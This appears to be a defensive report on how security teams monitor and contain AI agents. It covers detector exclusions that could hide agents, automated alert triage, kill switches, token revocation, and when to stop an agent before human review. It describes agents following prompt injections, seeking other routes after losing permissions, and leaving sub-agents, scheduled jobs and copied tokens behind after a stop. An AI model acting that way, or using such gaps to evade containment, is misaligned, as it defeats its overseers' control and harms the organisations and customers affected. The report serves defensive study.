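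Sharing credentials between programs or giving one agent several, both described earlier, also distorts the totals. Programs that share a key could together exceed the threshold without any incident, while an agent with two accounts might stay below it on each.

A detector like Uber's also provides very little to combine, because it gives only one verdict per session. The variety measure only helps if other systems report on the same agent, so a SOC would need to include alerts from EDR, sign-in logs and the tool gateway. Nobody has yet shown that the ranking would then work as well as it did on the dataset with 44 true alerts. If it did, an analyst in the illustration above could read 12 alerts a day instead of 116 and miss almost none of the correct ones.

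### Exclusions that nobody removes

When a rule raises too many false alerts, a SOC can quickly add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore one harmless cause and keeps the rest of it working. Dhananjeyan and U studied what happens to exclusions afterwards. They used SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many security products and teams draw on, because companies rarely publish their own.

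The researchers used a program to compare successive versions of 2,355 rules, covering 8,234 changes over about nine years. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every removal. Among rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions lasted at least three years.

These counts depend on how well the program recognises exclusions, which are not labelled in the files. Its precision was 83% and its recall 91% when measured against the researchers' own blinded hand labels. About one in six of the changes it counted was therefore probably not an exclusion, but this error is much too small to explain the imbalance.

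Many of these changes are easy to overlook. One rule watches for programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because intruders steal passwords from it. In November 2021 a maintainer added one program to the rule's existing list of exceptions, with a note about false positives, and left the rule's structure unchanged. Such additions to existing lists account for 31% of all narrowing.

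Exclusions also vary in how easily an intruder can exploit them. The exception in the LSASS rule specifies a program's full path in a protected Windows folder, so an intruder would need administrator rights to put a file there. Other exclusions specify only a file name, so an intruder can evade the rule by giving a malicious program that name. A program without special rights can meet 64.1% of exclusions based on file paths, while 33.0% require such rights.

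An old exclusion can still be valid. If a backup program caused false alerts in 2022 and still runs the same way, there is no reason to remove its exclusion. Long-lived exclusions are more worrying in rules that provide the only coverage of an attack technique. About a quarter of the techniques the collection covers (84 of 329) depend on a single rule. Exclusions lasted just as long in those rules as in the others, so maintainers seem not to have reviewed them any sooner.

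### How an old exclusion can cover a new agent

An example from Dhananjeyan and U, who didn't study agents, suggests how an exclusion could hide an agent. A rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. Defender removes and recreates its tasks during upgrades, which caused false alerts. In December 2022 a maintainer made the rule ignore every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which is how Windows marks a machine's own account.

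That was a reasonable fix when the programs running under machine accounts did the same thing every time. But an AI agent that a company installs as a system service may also run under a machine account. If the agent disabled Defender's tasks because they slowed the machine down, the rule would not raise an alert.

Exclusions for developers' tools could create the same gap. Suppose a SOC has a rule that flags scripts that read saved passwords, but the rule excludes scripts started by the company's code editor because a testing tool kept triggering alerts. A year later, the company adds a coding agent to the editor. The exclusion now covers every script the agent runs, including one it starts because of a prompt injection. Whoever installed the agent may not have known about the exclusion, which was reasonable when it was written.

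SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a single company might review its exclusions more or less often than they do. A company that copies SigmaHQ's public rules also copies their exclusions. Dhananjeyan and U recommend starting a review with exclusions that are broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. Before installing an agent, a company could also list the exclusions that cover the agent's account, programs and folders. The SOC could then rewrite those exclusions to exempt only the tool they were written for, or set the rules to record the agent's activity without raising an alert.

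### Elastic's triage in under three minutes

Elastic's security team takes a different approach and lets software investigate the alerts. In an account of the system, Elastic says that an investigation which took an analyst 30 minutes now finishes in under three. The team handles tens of thousands of alerts a month from laptops, servers and cloud services. Each alert goes through up to four stages:

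1. Fixed queries look for known harmless causes. For alerts that involve an internet address, up to 16 queries check whether the address belongs to the company or its staff. If any of them finds a match, the system closes the alert without using a language model.
2. For the remaining alerts, more queries gather background from over 20 sources, such as the user's job, recent logins and other alerts from the past 72 hours.
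3. A triage agent reads this material and gives a verdict, an assessment and a confidence level. If it is highly confident that the alert is false, the system closes the alert, usually within a minute of its arrival.
4. Specialised agents investigate everything else, and a final agent writes a verdict into a case for a human analyst.

The queries run first because they are fast, use no tokens and always return the same result for the same data. The triage agent uses about 50,000 tokens per alert, so 20,000 alerts a month would use about a billion. Elastic also lists invented facts, prompt injection and inconsistent reasoning as risks of language models that queries avoid. These reasons are sensible, and other companies could use the same design with different products.

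Elastic measured these times itself on a system built with software it sells. They cover the automated investigation but exclude the time an analyst needs to read the case and decide whether to agree. Elastic's figure is for its alerts in general, so it doesn't measure performance on alerts about AI agents specifically.

### Alerts that the software closes by mistake

Speed doesn't measure how often the system closes alerts raised by real attacks, and overall accuracy measures it poorly. If one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, as in the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, a program that closed every alert would be 99.99% accurate while missing every attack.

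A fixed query can make the same mistake every time. One that Elastic published checks whether anyone has signed in through Okta, a login service, from the alert's address in the past 24 hours with a low risk rating. If so, the system closes the alert. The query doesn't check whether the login and the alert involve the same user.

This check could be a problem for agents in particular, because an agent on an employee's laptop normally connects from the same address as the employee, who may well have signed in properly that morning. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent copy files from a cloud account, and the SIEM raises an alert. If this check applied to the rule, the system would close the alert because of the employee's login. Elastic's engineers choose which checks run for each rule, so they could leave this one out for rules about agents.

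The triage agent could also repeat its mistakes. As background, it receives earlier cases with the same details, including whether an analyst or agent marked any of them as a false positive. This saves work when the earlier verdict was right. If it was wrong, it gives the agent a reason to close the next alert from the same attack, much as an exclusion would, but without being written into a rule.

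A SOC could look for such errors by having analysts reopen a random sample of closed alerts or by planting attacks. With random sampling, analysts would have to review about 3,000 closures and find no errors to show that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong, by the same rule of three as before. That would take 750 hours at 15 minutes per review. Planted attacks would probably reveal more per hour of work, because the SOC knows in advance which alerts should stay open. Some of these attacks should run through the company's own agents, on employees' laptops and with valid logins, because the address check would be most likely to close the alerts they trigger.

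## What an automated playbook can do to stop an agent

When an alert about an agent survives triage, the SOC has to decide how much of the agent's activity to stop. Only 11% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, PYMNTS reports. But a playbook has many options besides a full block, and some barely interrupt the agent's work.

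### Nine actions in order of disruption

The table describes how each action usually works. Products differ, so a company should try every action on a test agent before relying on it.

| Action | What it stops | What continues | How to reverse it | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | Nothing | The whole task | Return to normal logging | Older entries, if a log of fixed size fills up |
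| Slow requests | Fast bulk copying | Every action, at a lower rate | Lift the limit | The agent's normal timing |
| Require approval for the next tool call | The next call that passes the checkpoint | Calls in progress; commands that bypass the checkpoint | Approve the call | Unsaved session data, if the wait causes a timeout |
| Withdraw one permission | New access to one resource | All other access; use of data already copied | Grant it again | The original grant's date, scope and approver |
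| Revoke tokens | Renewal of access | Open sessions; tokens that a service accepts until they expire | Issue new tokens, perhaps after new consent | The provider's record of the token |
| Block network traffic | Connections by the blocked route | Local programs; other routes | Remove the block | The outside server's replies; logs that use the same route |
| End the process | One program | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, copied tokens | Restart it, usually without unsaved work | Memory, open connections, temporary files |
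| Isolate the machine | Nearly all its network traffic | Local programs; the same credentials elsewhere | Reconnect it | Logs it hasn't sent yet |
| Disable the identity | New sign-ins | Tokens that are still valid; the agent's other identities | Re-enable it and sign in again | Session history that the provider stores under the account |

The order of the last two depends on the agent. Disabling an identity that only one agent uses is less disruptive than isolating a server that runs ten programs.

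A rate limit works against bulk theft. An agent limited to 50 records an hour would need 80 hours to copy 4,000 customer records, which gives analysts time to notice. The limit doesn't protect an SSH key, which the agent can read in one request.

An approval step needs a checkpoint, such as a gateway or a hook like those Uber uses to block credentials. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells hooks for several coding agents, acknowledges that hooks alone can't catch every action an agent takes. The approval request should also go to someone other than the agent's user, because some Uber employees approved more than 50 actions in one session.

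An agent that loses a permission while it is running may look for another way in, as one at Uber did when a certificate had expired, whereas a fixed program would usually just fail with an error. A SOC should therefore hold the agent's tool calls before changing its permissions. The gateway should keep a held call waiting rather than refuse it, because the agent may try to work around a refusal.

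The order of the steps also affects what evidence survives. Ending a process erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the agent's latest instructions. Names in a Windows computer's DNS cache can expire within minutes. If a company collects agent sessions once an hour, as Uber does, isolating a laptop could leave up to an hour of uncollected records on it. EDR software usually keeps its own connection open during isolation, so an analyst may still be able to retrieve them.

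### Why an agent can keep working after revocation

Some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session, according to Help Net Security's report on the Delinea survey.

Many access tokens are self-contained, so the service that receives one checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the sign-in service to see whether anyone has revoked it. If a SOC revokes the sales agent's refresh token at 14:00 and its current access token expires at 14:45, the agent can't get a new access token but may still be able to use the current one for 45 minutes. At the Hugging Face attacker's pace of one action every 11 seconds, it could take about 245 more actions in that time.

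Other services check the token only once, then open their own session, such as a browser session or a database connection, which can outlast the token. The agent may also no longer need access, because it has already copied the data to its own disk and can keep working on it there.

A playbook therefore has to end the session at each service as well as revoke the credential. According to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026), software from Pondurance, which runs outsourced SOCs, can automatically end a user's active Microsoft 365 sessions, revoke OAuth and refresh tokens, and suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed the case. If a service's sessions can't be ended remotely, the SOC can block the agent's traffic to it until the last token expires.

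Short-lived tokens, such as those Uber issues to its internal agents, reduce the problem because any token a revoked agent holds soon expires. The SOC should still search for requests made with the token after it was revoked, since a successful one shows that containment was incomplete.

### What one stopped process leaves behind

Suppose the sales agent has handed part of its work to a sub-agent on a cloud service, scheduled a script to run every night, and saved a copy of its token in a shared folder. If an analyst ends the agent's process, the sub-agent and the nightly script will still run, and the copied token will still be in the folder.

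The sub-agent runs on another machine, so it doesn't appear in the first machine's process tree. Even on the same machine, a program that the agent started can keep running after the agent stops. The scheduled job belongs to the operating system, which will start the script at night whether or not the agent still exists. Anyone who can read the shared folder can use the token until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent may also come back, because companies often run services under software that restarts them after a crash and treats a forced stop as one.

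Other agents can also pick up such leftovers, as happened in the AISI test. To find them, the SOC can start from the agent's session and list all the programs, scheduled jobs, credentials and files in shared storage that the agent created, along with any calls it made to other agents. This is much easier if every sub-agent passed on a trace identifier.

### Agents that share an account

An agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee's or system's login, as PYMNTS points out. If the SOC disables that login, it also locks out the employee or system.

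With delegated access, the agent uses the salesperson's own account, so suspending it would stop the agent but also lock her out of her email and calendar. The SOC could instead withdraw only the consent she gave the agent, which would leave her own access in place. This works if the attacker has only the agent's token. If the attacker also has her password, the SOC has to suspend the account.

Disabling a shared service account can do more damage. Suppose the sales agent uses the same API key as the system that takes customers' orders, which handles 200 orders an hour. Suspending the key for 30 minutes to investigate would hold up about 100 orders. If the SOC revokes the key, someone has to install a new one in every program that used it, so a mistake takes longer to correct. A playbook should suspend a shared credential before revoking it, if the service allows suspension.

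According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, JetStream's software can disable one agent without disrupting other AI workflows. Any such product still has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs, which it can't do if they share an API key. A company that can't yet give each agent its own credentials should at least list what else depends on each credential, so that the playbook can skip the automatic step for accounts that run production systems.

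### CrowdStrike's kill switch

In September 2026 a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. On 3 November CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, which is part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents.

An authorised administrator triggers CrowdStrike's kill switch, so it is not automatic. The switch stops the agent, prevents it from restarting, cuts it off from the company's network and records each action in an audit trail. CrowdStrike advertises that this happens at the agent's "root", where the agent runs, but adds that the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint".

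At launch, blocking an agent at the gateway probably cut it off from its model but left its process running on the machine. A script the agent had already started might continue. An agent whose model runs locally might also continue, because its requests never reach the gateway. CrowdStrike makes the same objection to competitors' network tools, which it says "can't stop the action".

CrowdStrike's two announcements also differ on how widely the switch blocks a restart. In one, the block covers only the chosen machine or group of machines, while in the other it covers the whole organisation. The difference matters if an administrator stops the wrong agent. An administrator could presumably lift the block by changing the policy, but CrowdStrike doesn't explain how, or what happens to the agent's unfinished work.

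Other CrowdStrike controls act without an administrator. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in September that Guardian can prevent unapproved types of agent from running on a company's machines. A separate identity product withdraws an agent's access when monitoring detects that the agent is misusing its permissions. CrowdStrike claims that this happens "before damage is done". That would require monitoring to detect the misuse before the first harmful request, and services to enforce the withdrawal immediately.

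Neither kill switch announcement includes an independent test, a stopping time or a count of failed stops. The outside support comes from a customer's security chief, who says the switch lets his company approve more agents. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security vendor, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks it is harder to identify the right agent in time and to prove afterwards what it did. The events of Saturday evening at Hugging Face support his view, because a switch that needs an administrator can't help until the alert reaches one.

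### Blackpoint's automatic account suspension

Blackpoint Cyber (2026), which runs a SOC for smaller companies' IT providers, released a product in July that acts before human review. It protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts from attackers using stolen credentials. Blackpoint didn't build it specifically for AI agents, but it would affect any agent that works through a person's account.

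The triggers include suspicious logins, stolen session tokens and new inbox rules, which thieves use to hide or forward email. If the software's confidence passes a threshold, it suspends the account, ends active sessions and forces a password reset. It sends cases below the threshold to an analyst, along with its reasoning. In a sample case on Blackpoint Cyber's product page, the software blocks the account 11 seconds after detecting the login and notifies the human team after 21 seconds.

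The page also shows the kind of evidence that leads to a suspension. Someone signed in from an unfamiliar data centre, on a device new to the account, using a session identifier that had just appeared under another user. The reused session identifier is strong evidence of theft. The other two signs are weaker when agents are involved, because an agent that a salesperson connected this morning may well run in a data centre and be new to her account.

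To undo a mistaken suspension, the customer contacts Blackpoint and an analyst re-enables the account. Blackpoint says it then adjusts the model to avoid repeating the error. The owner presumably still has to set a new password and sign in again, and an agent that relied on her session may need a new connection.

The reversal can also happen by accident. Many companies keep the master copy of their accounts on their own servers and synchronise it with Microsoft's cloud. Blackpoint warns customers to disable the account there too, or the next synchronisation could switch it back on. Blackpoint's list of automatic steps doesn't include withdrawing consent given to an application, so a malicious application might regain access when the account's owner does.

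Blackpoint claims an average containment time of under two minutes, based on its own 2026 data, but it gives no number of cases, false positive rate or independent test. The press release puts the number of breaches in the training data in the "hundreds", while Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, published the same day, puts it in the "thousands".

Blackpoint introduced its software in a way worth copying. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that for months the software only recommended actions, while analysts checked whether they would have done the same. Blackpoint hasn't published how often the analysts agreed with the recommendations.

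### A playbook for unusual reads followed by an upload

The following playbook is for the sales agent from earlier sections, which reads about 400 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. Here the agent has its own identity, runs on a company server and calls its tools through a gateway. It normally sends briefings only to company staff. The thresholds and times are examples. A company would set its own from its logs.

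1. Trigger: the agent reads more than 550 records in a day, which is three standard deviations above its average, or opens a category of record for the first time. Within an hour, it sends more than 1 MB to a destination that no sales agent has contacted in 90 days. Both events must have the same trace identifier, or the same agent identity and server.
2. First evidence: software saves the list of running programs, open connections and recent name lookups, which takes a few seconds.
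3. First reversible step: the server's firewall blocks all outside traffic except to the log collector, and the gateway holds the agent's next tool call. The agent keeps its process, tokens and permissions.
4. Remaining evidence: software copies the session record, the server's memory, the agent's permissions and token identifiers, and any jobs or files it has created. The copies go to storage that the agent can't reach.
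5. Time limit: the system pages the on-call analyst when the hold starts, and a second analyst and the agent's sponsor after five minutes. If nobody has decided after 15 minutes, it disables the agent's identity and ends its sessions, but deletes nothing.
6. Human decision: the analyst compares the instruction with the records and the destination, and asks the person who gave the instruction whether they wanted the upload. The analyst then releases the agent, ends the task or treats the case as an attack.
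7. Recovery: the team removes the cause and anything the agent left running, and issues new credentials if the old ones may have leaked. A named manager approves the restart. For the first 14 days, the agent has a fixed limit of 550 records a day and needs approval for every outside transfer.

The software blocks the upload before capturing most of the evidence because copying a server's memory takes time. If the upload runs at 10 MB a second, copying memory for a minute first would let another 600 MB out. Blocking destroys little evidence, since the software has already saved the list of connections.

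The 15-minute default suits this agent because salespeople can write their own briefings for an afternoon. It would be a poor choice for an agent that dispatches repair crews. Whether software should act before a person has reviewed the evidence is a wider question. The limit is also there because a held tool call may time out, giving the agent the kind of error that could lead it to try another route.

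Suppose a salesperson asks for briefings on 1,200 trade fair visitors and tells the agent to upload them to the organiser's website. The playbook triggers, as its rules require. The analyst phones her, confirms that the company has approved the transfer, and releases the agent after eight minutes. The analyst should allow that destination only for this agent and only until the fair ends, or the exception could become another exclusion that nobody removes.

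If the upload came from a prompt injection instead, the analyst would revoke the agent's tokens, find the injected text and check whether other agents have read it. The company would also have to find out which records were uploaded before the block and tell the affected customers.

PointGuard AI's *implement agent kill switches*, a vendor's guide, recommends deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and under what conditions. Teams should decide the same things about restarts, as OpenAI's premature restart on 7 July showed. Before approving a restart, a manager should see evidence that the cause is gone, such as a test in which the agent reads the same malicious text and doesn't follow it.

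Before switching on the automatic steps, the company could run the playbook for a month in a mode that only records what it would have done. The SOC would then know how many holds to expect each week. It should also rehearse the full sequence on a copy of the agent that has a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a spare token, and check whether any of the three still works at the end.

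## Acting before a human reviews the evidence: the case for and against

The sales agent's playbook blocks outside traffic before an analyst reviews the evidence. Few organisations seem to give software even that much authority. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, reported in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 11% of respondents automatically block an action when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require a person to approve it and 24% require a log entry. The release doesn't include a response for the other 27%.

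Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Respondents described their organisations' rules, which staff may not always follow. Blocking one action is a smaller step than stopping an agent, so the share that would automatically stop an agent may be lower than 11%.

### What can happen during a half-hour review

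Some harm can't be undone by the time a review ends. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, ending the session won't get the list back. At Uber, exposed credentials had often left the company before an analyst saw the alert.

Reviewers also work much more slowly than agents. The agent at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, so it would take about 80 more actions during a 30-minute review, or about 160 on its busiest day. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger, because most of the agent's actions failed and many took place outside Hugging Face's systems.

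The harm from waiting for human review depends on when the damage occurs. Bulk data theft takes time, so stopping it halfway saves about half of the data. An attacker can steal a single SSH key with one request, and an automatic stop that begins after that request is too late to protect it. Acting before review therefore helps most when harm builds up gradually or an attack needs several stages.

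The Hugging Face attack needed several stages. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a vendor's summary of the timeline, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to full control of machines in Hugging Face's clusters. If someone had started a 30-minute review at the foothold, it would have ended more than four hours before the attacker gained full control.

### Delays that lasted days or weeks

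The most damaging delays of 2026 were much longer than half an hour. OpenAI permanently shut down its tests 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and the intrusion into the Medicare portal went unnoticed for 54 days. Saving half an hour would have shortened the 23-day delay by less than 0.1%. A sceptic can fairly argue that these organisations needed to search their records, get warnings to the right people and decide who could stop a test, and that faster containment would not have solved those problems.

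However, an automatic stop takes effect even when nobody answers the alert. At Hugging Face, software could have isolated a compromised machine on Saturday evening without waiting for someone to read the alert. At OpenAI on 27 June, the on-call staff only had to decide that the test could continue. An automatic pause would have required them to justify restarting it. They might have restarted it anyway, as OpenAI did after the repair in July. An automatic stop would not have stopped the Medicare intrusion, because no alert is known to have triggered.

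The 2026 incidents therefore support automatic action mainly as a safe default for when people are absent or unsure. They are weaker evidence that a 30-minute review is too slow for companies.

### False alarms, provoked stops and lost evidence

The most obvious objection is that false alarms stop legitimate work. This happened to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. A company with no other model to use would have lost time during an incident.

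An attacker could also trigger an automatic suspension on purpose. Suppose a support agent answers 200 customer emails an hour, and someone emails it a crude instruction to reveal passwords. The agent ignores the instruction, but a detector recognises the wording and a playbook suspends the agent. One email has stopped support for every customer, and the sender can do it again once the agent is back. The alert would count as correct because the email did contain an attack. People have long locked others out of their accounts in a similar way, by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

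A better playbook would quarantine the email, and suspend the agent only if the agent had started to follow the instruction. The company could also limit the number of automatic stops per hour and send the rest to an analyst. An attacker who knew the limit could use it up with harmless alerts before the real attack, so reaching the limit should trigger a page.

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that someone who can get text in front of a defending agent can try to push it towards a particular action. An attacker might try to make a language model close an alert about a real attack or isolate a healthy server. A fixed rule doesn't follow instructions in a log, but an attacker can still create the activity that the rule counts.

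Stopping an agent early can also destroy evidence, because it erases the process's memory. It may also warn an intruder, who can switch to another stolen token that the SOC hasn't found. But evidence can also be lost while the SOC waits. The thief who used Drift's tokens, for example, deleted query jobs to hide the theft. The sales agent's playbook limits both risks to evidence by saving what it can capture most quickly just before the block.

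Responsibility is harder to settle when software, rather than an identifiable analyst, wrongly shuts down an ordering system, because the cause could be the vendor's detector, the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who approved the playbook. The SOC may not even know whose work it has stopped. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals found fragmented responsibility for agents' access. A company can avoid some of this confusion by naming an owner for every automatic action before switching it on.

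### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025 many organisations found that Microsoft Entra ID, the sign-in service, had locked out some of their users. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator describes being unable to sign in to Teams on Saturday 19 April. The log showed that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had invalidated the account's refresh tokens at 05:01 UTC. Microsoft had added the component to the company's directory about a minute earlier. Entra also listed the account's credentials as leaked.

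Microsoft's support team explained the cause to customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some short-lived refresh tokens for "a small percentage of users", when it should have logged only metadata about them. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it inadvertently generated alerts in Entra ID Protection that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft had no indication that anyone had accessed the tokens without authorisation. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the mistaken alerts to TechRadar (*A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*).

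The statement doesn't include the number of locked accounts or affected organisations, and its "small percentage" refers to users whose tokens Microsoft had logged. Office 365 for IT Pros had one affected account, and an administrator quoted by TechRadar had about half a dozen.

In the statement, Microsoft also dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day after the log entry. The hours match, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date.

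Some administrators heard a different explanation at first. According to a post on Wancore, one administrator reported that a Microsoft engineer had blamed the rollout of the MACE component. Both explanations could be true, since the component could have revoked the tokens because of the logging error.

Invalidating the tokens should only have required users to sign in again. The lockouts happened because the false alerts also raised the accounts' risk level, which triggered Conditional Access rules that blocked them. In at least some organisations, these rules worked as intended but acted on a false alert. The error also affected many organisations at once, which a company wouldn't expect from its own history of false alarms.

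There were signs that the alerts were wrong. The administrator quoted by TechRadar saw no risky sign-ins or other detections for the blocked users, who all had multi-factor authentication. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* adds that the lockouts affected people who signed in without passwords, which made a leaked password an unlikely explanation. Requiring a second sign of compromise would have kept these people working, but it would also have delayed the response to a real leak that left no other trace.

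Administrators could restore access by marking users as safe or resetting their passwords. Petri recommends checking when Entra last updated each user's risk level and clearing only the accounts affected by this error. Checking hundreds of accounts takes time, and an administrator in a hurry might clear one that an attacker has compromised.

The lockouts affected people's accounts, and none of these reports mentions AI agents. But an agent with delegated access also depends on a refresh token, so a similar mistake could stop a salesperson and her agent at the same time.

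### When acting first costs less than waiting

A company can compare the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, L the harm avoided by not waiting for a review, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L, because the harm occurs only if the alert is right. Acting first has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the stop is wrongful only if the alert is wrong. Acting first is therefore cheaper when:

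p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the company should act first when:

p > C / (C + L)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker is using an agent to copy customer data, the harm grows by $600 a minute, and a review takes 30 minutes. L is then $18,000. If a wrongful stop only delays some sales briefings and costs $2,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 20,000, or 10%. If it also takes down the ordering system and costs $50,000, the threshold is 50,000 / 68,000, or about 74%.

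Uber's analysts judged 34% of the sessions in their review queue to be true positives. With these costs, a company with the same share of true positives should stop the sales agent before a human reviews the evidence, but wait for the review if the stop would also take down the ordering system. Stopping first and waiting would cost the same if a wrongful stop cost about $9,300.

The comparison overstates the case for automatic action. The most common true positives at Uber involved exposed credentials, and stopping an agent after such a leak prevents little further harm. L could therefore be close to zero for these alerts, even though they were correct.

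The next table shows how the threshold changes with the length of the review, still at $600 a minute. The $200 row could represent a brief hold on one tool call.

| Cost of a wrongful stop | 10-minute review (L = $6,000) | 30-minute review (L = $18,000) | Two-hour review (L = $72,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| $50,000 | 89% | 74% | 41% |

A company that reviews alerts quickly has less reason to let software act first. Review time should include the wait before someone opens the alert, which can be most of the delay on a Saturday evening.

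Under the rule, even very cheap stops can be unjustified. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 sessions a day, a detector that made no errors on its benchmark might still be right in only 0.6% of its alerts. At that precision, and with L at $18,000, acting first would pay off only if a wrongful stop cost less than about $100. A SOC with such a detector should improve the detector's precision before automating even a $200 hold.

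### What the rule leaves out

The calculation needs a reliable value for p, which a product's confidence score may not provide. A SOC can check by counting how many past alerts with a score of about 90% were right. If only half were, p for the next such alert is 50%.

The rule also assumes that the stop works completely. If a sub-agent or a copied token keeps working and the stop prevents only half the harm, L falls to $9,000. The two thresholds then rise from 10% to 18% and from 74% to 85%.

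Another assumption is that the analyst makes the same decision whether or not the agent has already been stopped. An analyst who would wrongly let a running agent continue might also wrongly release a stopped one, in which case stopping it first only keeps it from acting during the review. But if nobody responds, the agent stays stopped, and the benefit can be far greater than the rule implies.

Wrongly stopping many agents at once can do more harm than the sum of the individual stops. If one sales agent stops, a colleague can write its briefings by hand. If a faulty detector update stops all 500 of a company's agents, there may not be enough staff to replace them. The Entra lockouts had a common cause of this kind. A company should therefore limit how many agents one rule can stop before a person has to approve further stops.

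Expected costs also don't show how large a loss could be. A 1% chance of losing $1.8 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $18,000, but only the larger loss might bankrupt a small company. Such a company could reasonably act before a human reviews the evidence, even below the calculated threshold.

A company may also leave other people's losses out of L. OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face and Services Australia, so counting only OpenAI's own losses would have understated the losses from waiting. The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count or how to value the exposure of medical records.

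### Automatic action only where it is reversible

Slankamenac proposes that companies decide how much authority to give software based on the consequences of each action. Software could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval. Actions that are harder to undo, affect more systems or change who has access would need tighter limits, and some should be forbidden. He wants business leaders to decide which processes the company can't afford to interrupt, and security staff to build the controls that enforce those decisions.

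Many companies already grade agents' ordinary work by risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, 53% of organisations let agents do low-risk tasks autonomously and had people review higher-risk ones. The same idea could apply to containment, but stopping an agent can be disruptive even when its task is low-risk. For example, stopping an agent that only checks stock levels could halt a warehouse.

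Slankamenac thinks a company might accept having to reverse 1% or 2% of automatic actions by hand because they were false positives. If 98% of actions were right, acting first would make sense even if a wrongful stop did almost 49 times as much harm as a correct one prevented. He doesn't explain how a company would achieve that accuracy, and Uber found far lower accuracy in its review queue.

Undoing a technical change doesn't always undo its effects. Administrators could reverse the Entra lockouts, but they couldn't give people back the hours without access. A ten-minute hold on an agent that submits bids could make it miss a deadline. The test for acting before a review should therefore be whether the company can easily reverse both the change and its consequences within the time the review takes.

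With that condition, this is the most convincing compromise. A SOC could let software hold one tool call or block one unfamiliar destination, but require a person to approve anything that disables a shared account or stops a production system.

### How carefully people approve agents' actions

Requiring approval protects a company only if the approver examines the request. The available studies are about software developers, so they don't measure how carefully SOC analysts approve containment, but they give some idea of what happens when people have to approve agents' work repeatedly.

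Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can miss the harm these actions cause, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code. The 61% probably overstates the danger somewhat, since it includes developers who often approved only one type of action this way, and some types may be fairly harmless.

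Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and have more requests to approve. Whatever the reason, the result gives little support to the idea that awareness alone makes people careful. The answers are self-reported, and the participants came mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so they may not represent developers in general.

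Records of actual reviews point in a similar direction. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people as they reviewed code changes proposed by agents, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. They sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
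| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely after many uneventful reviews. But the agents' code may have improved instead, which would make both changes reasonable. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge they can't prove the cause.

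Approval of human developers' code fell over the same period, which is evidence against a general rise in leniency, but the agents may have improved. Even at the end, reviewers didn't approve the agent's change in most reviews. They also took longer to respond, with the median wait rising from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog. In a SOC with a similar backlog, approvals would take longer without being more careful.

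Approval requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often approval prevents harm.

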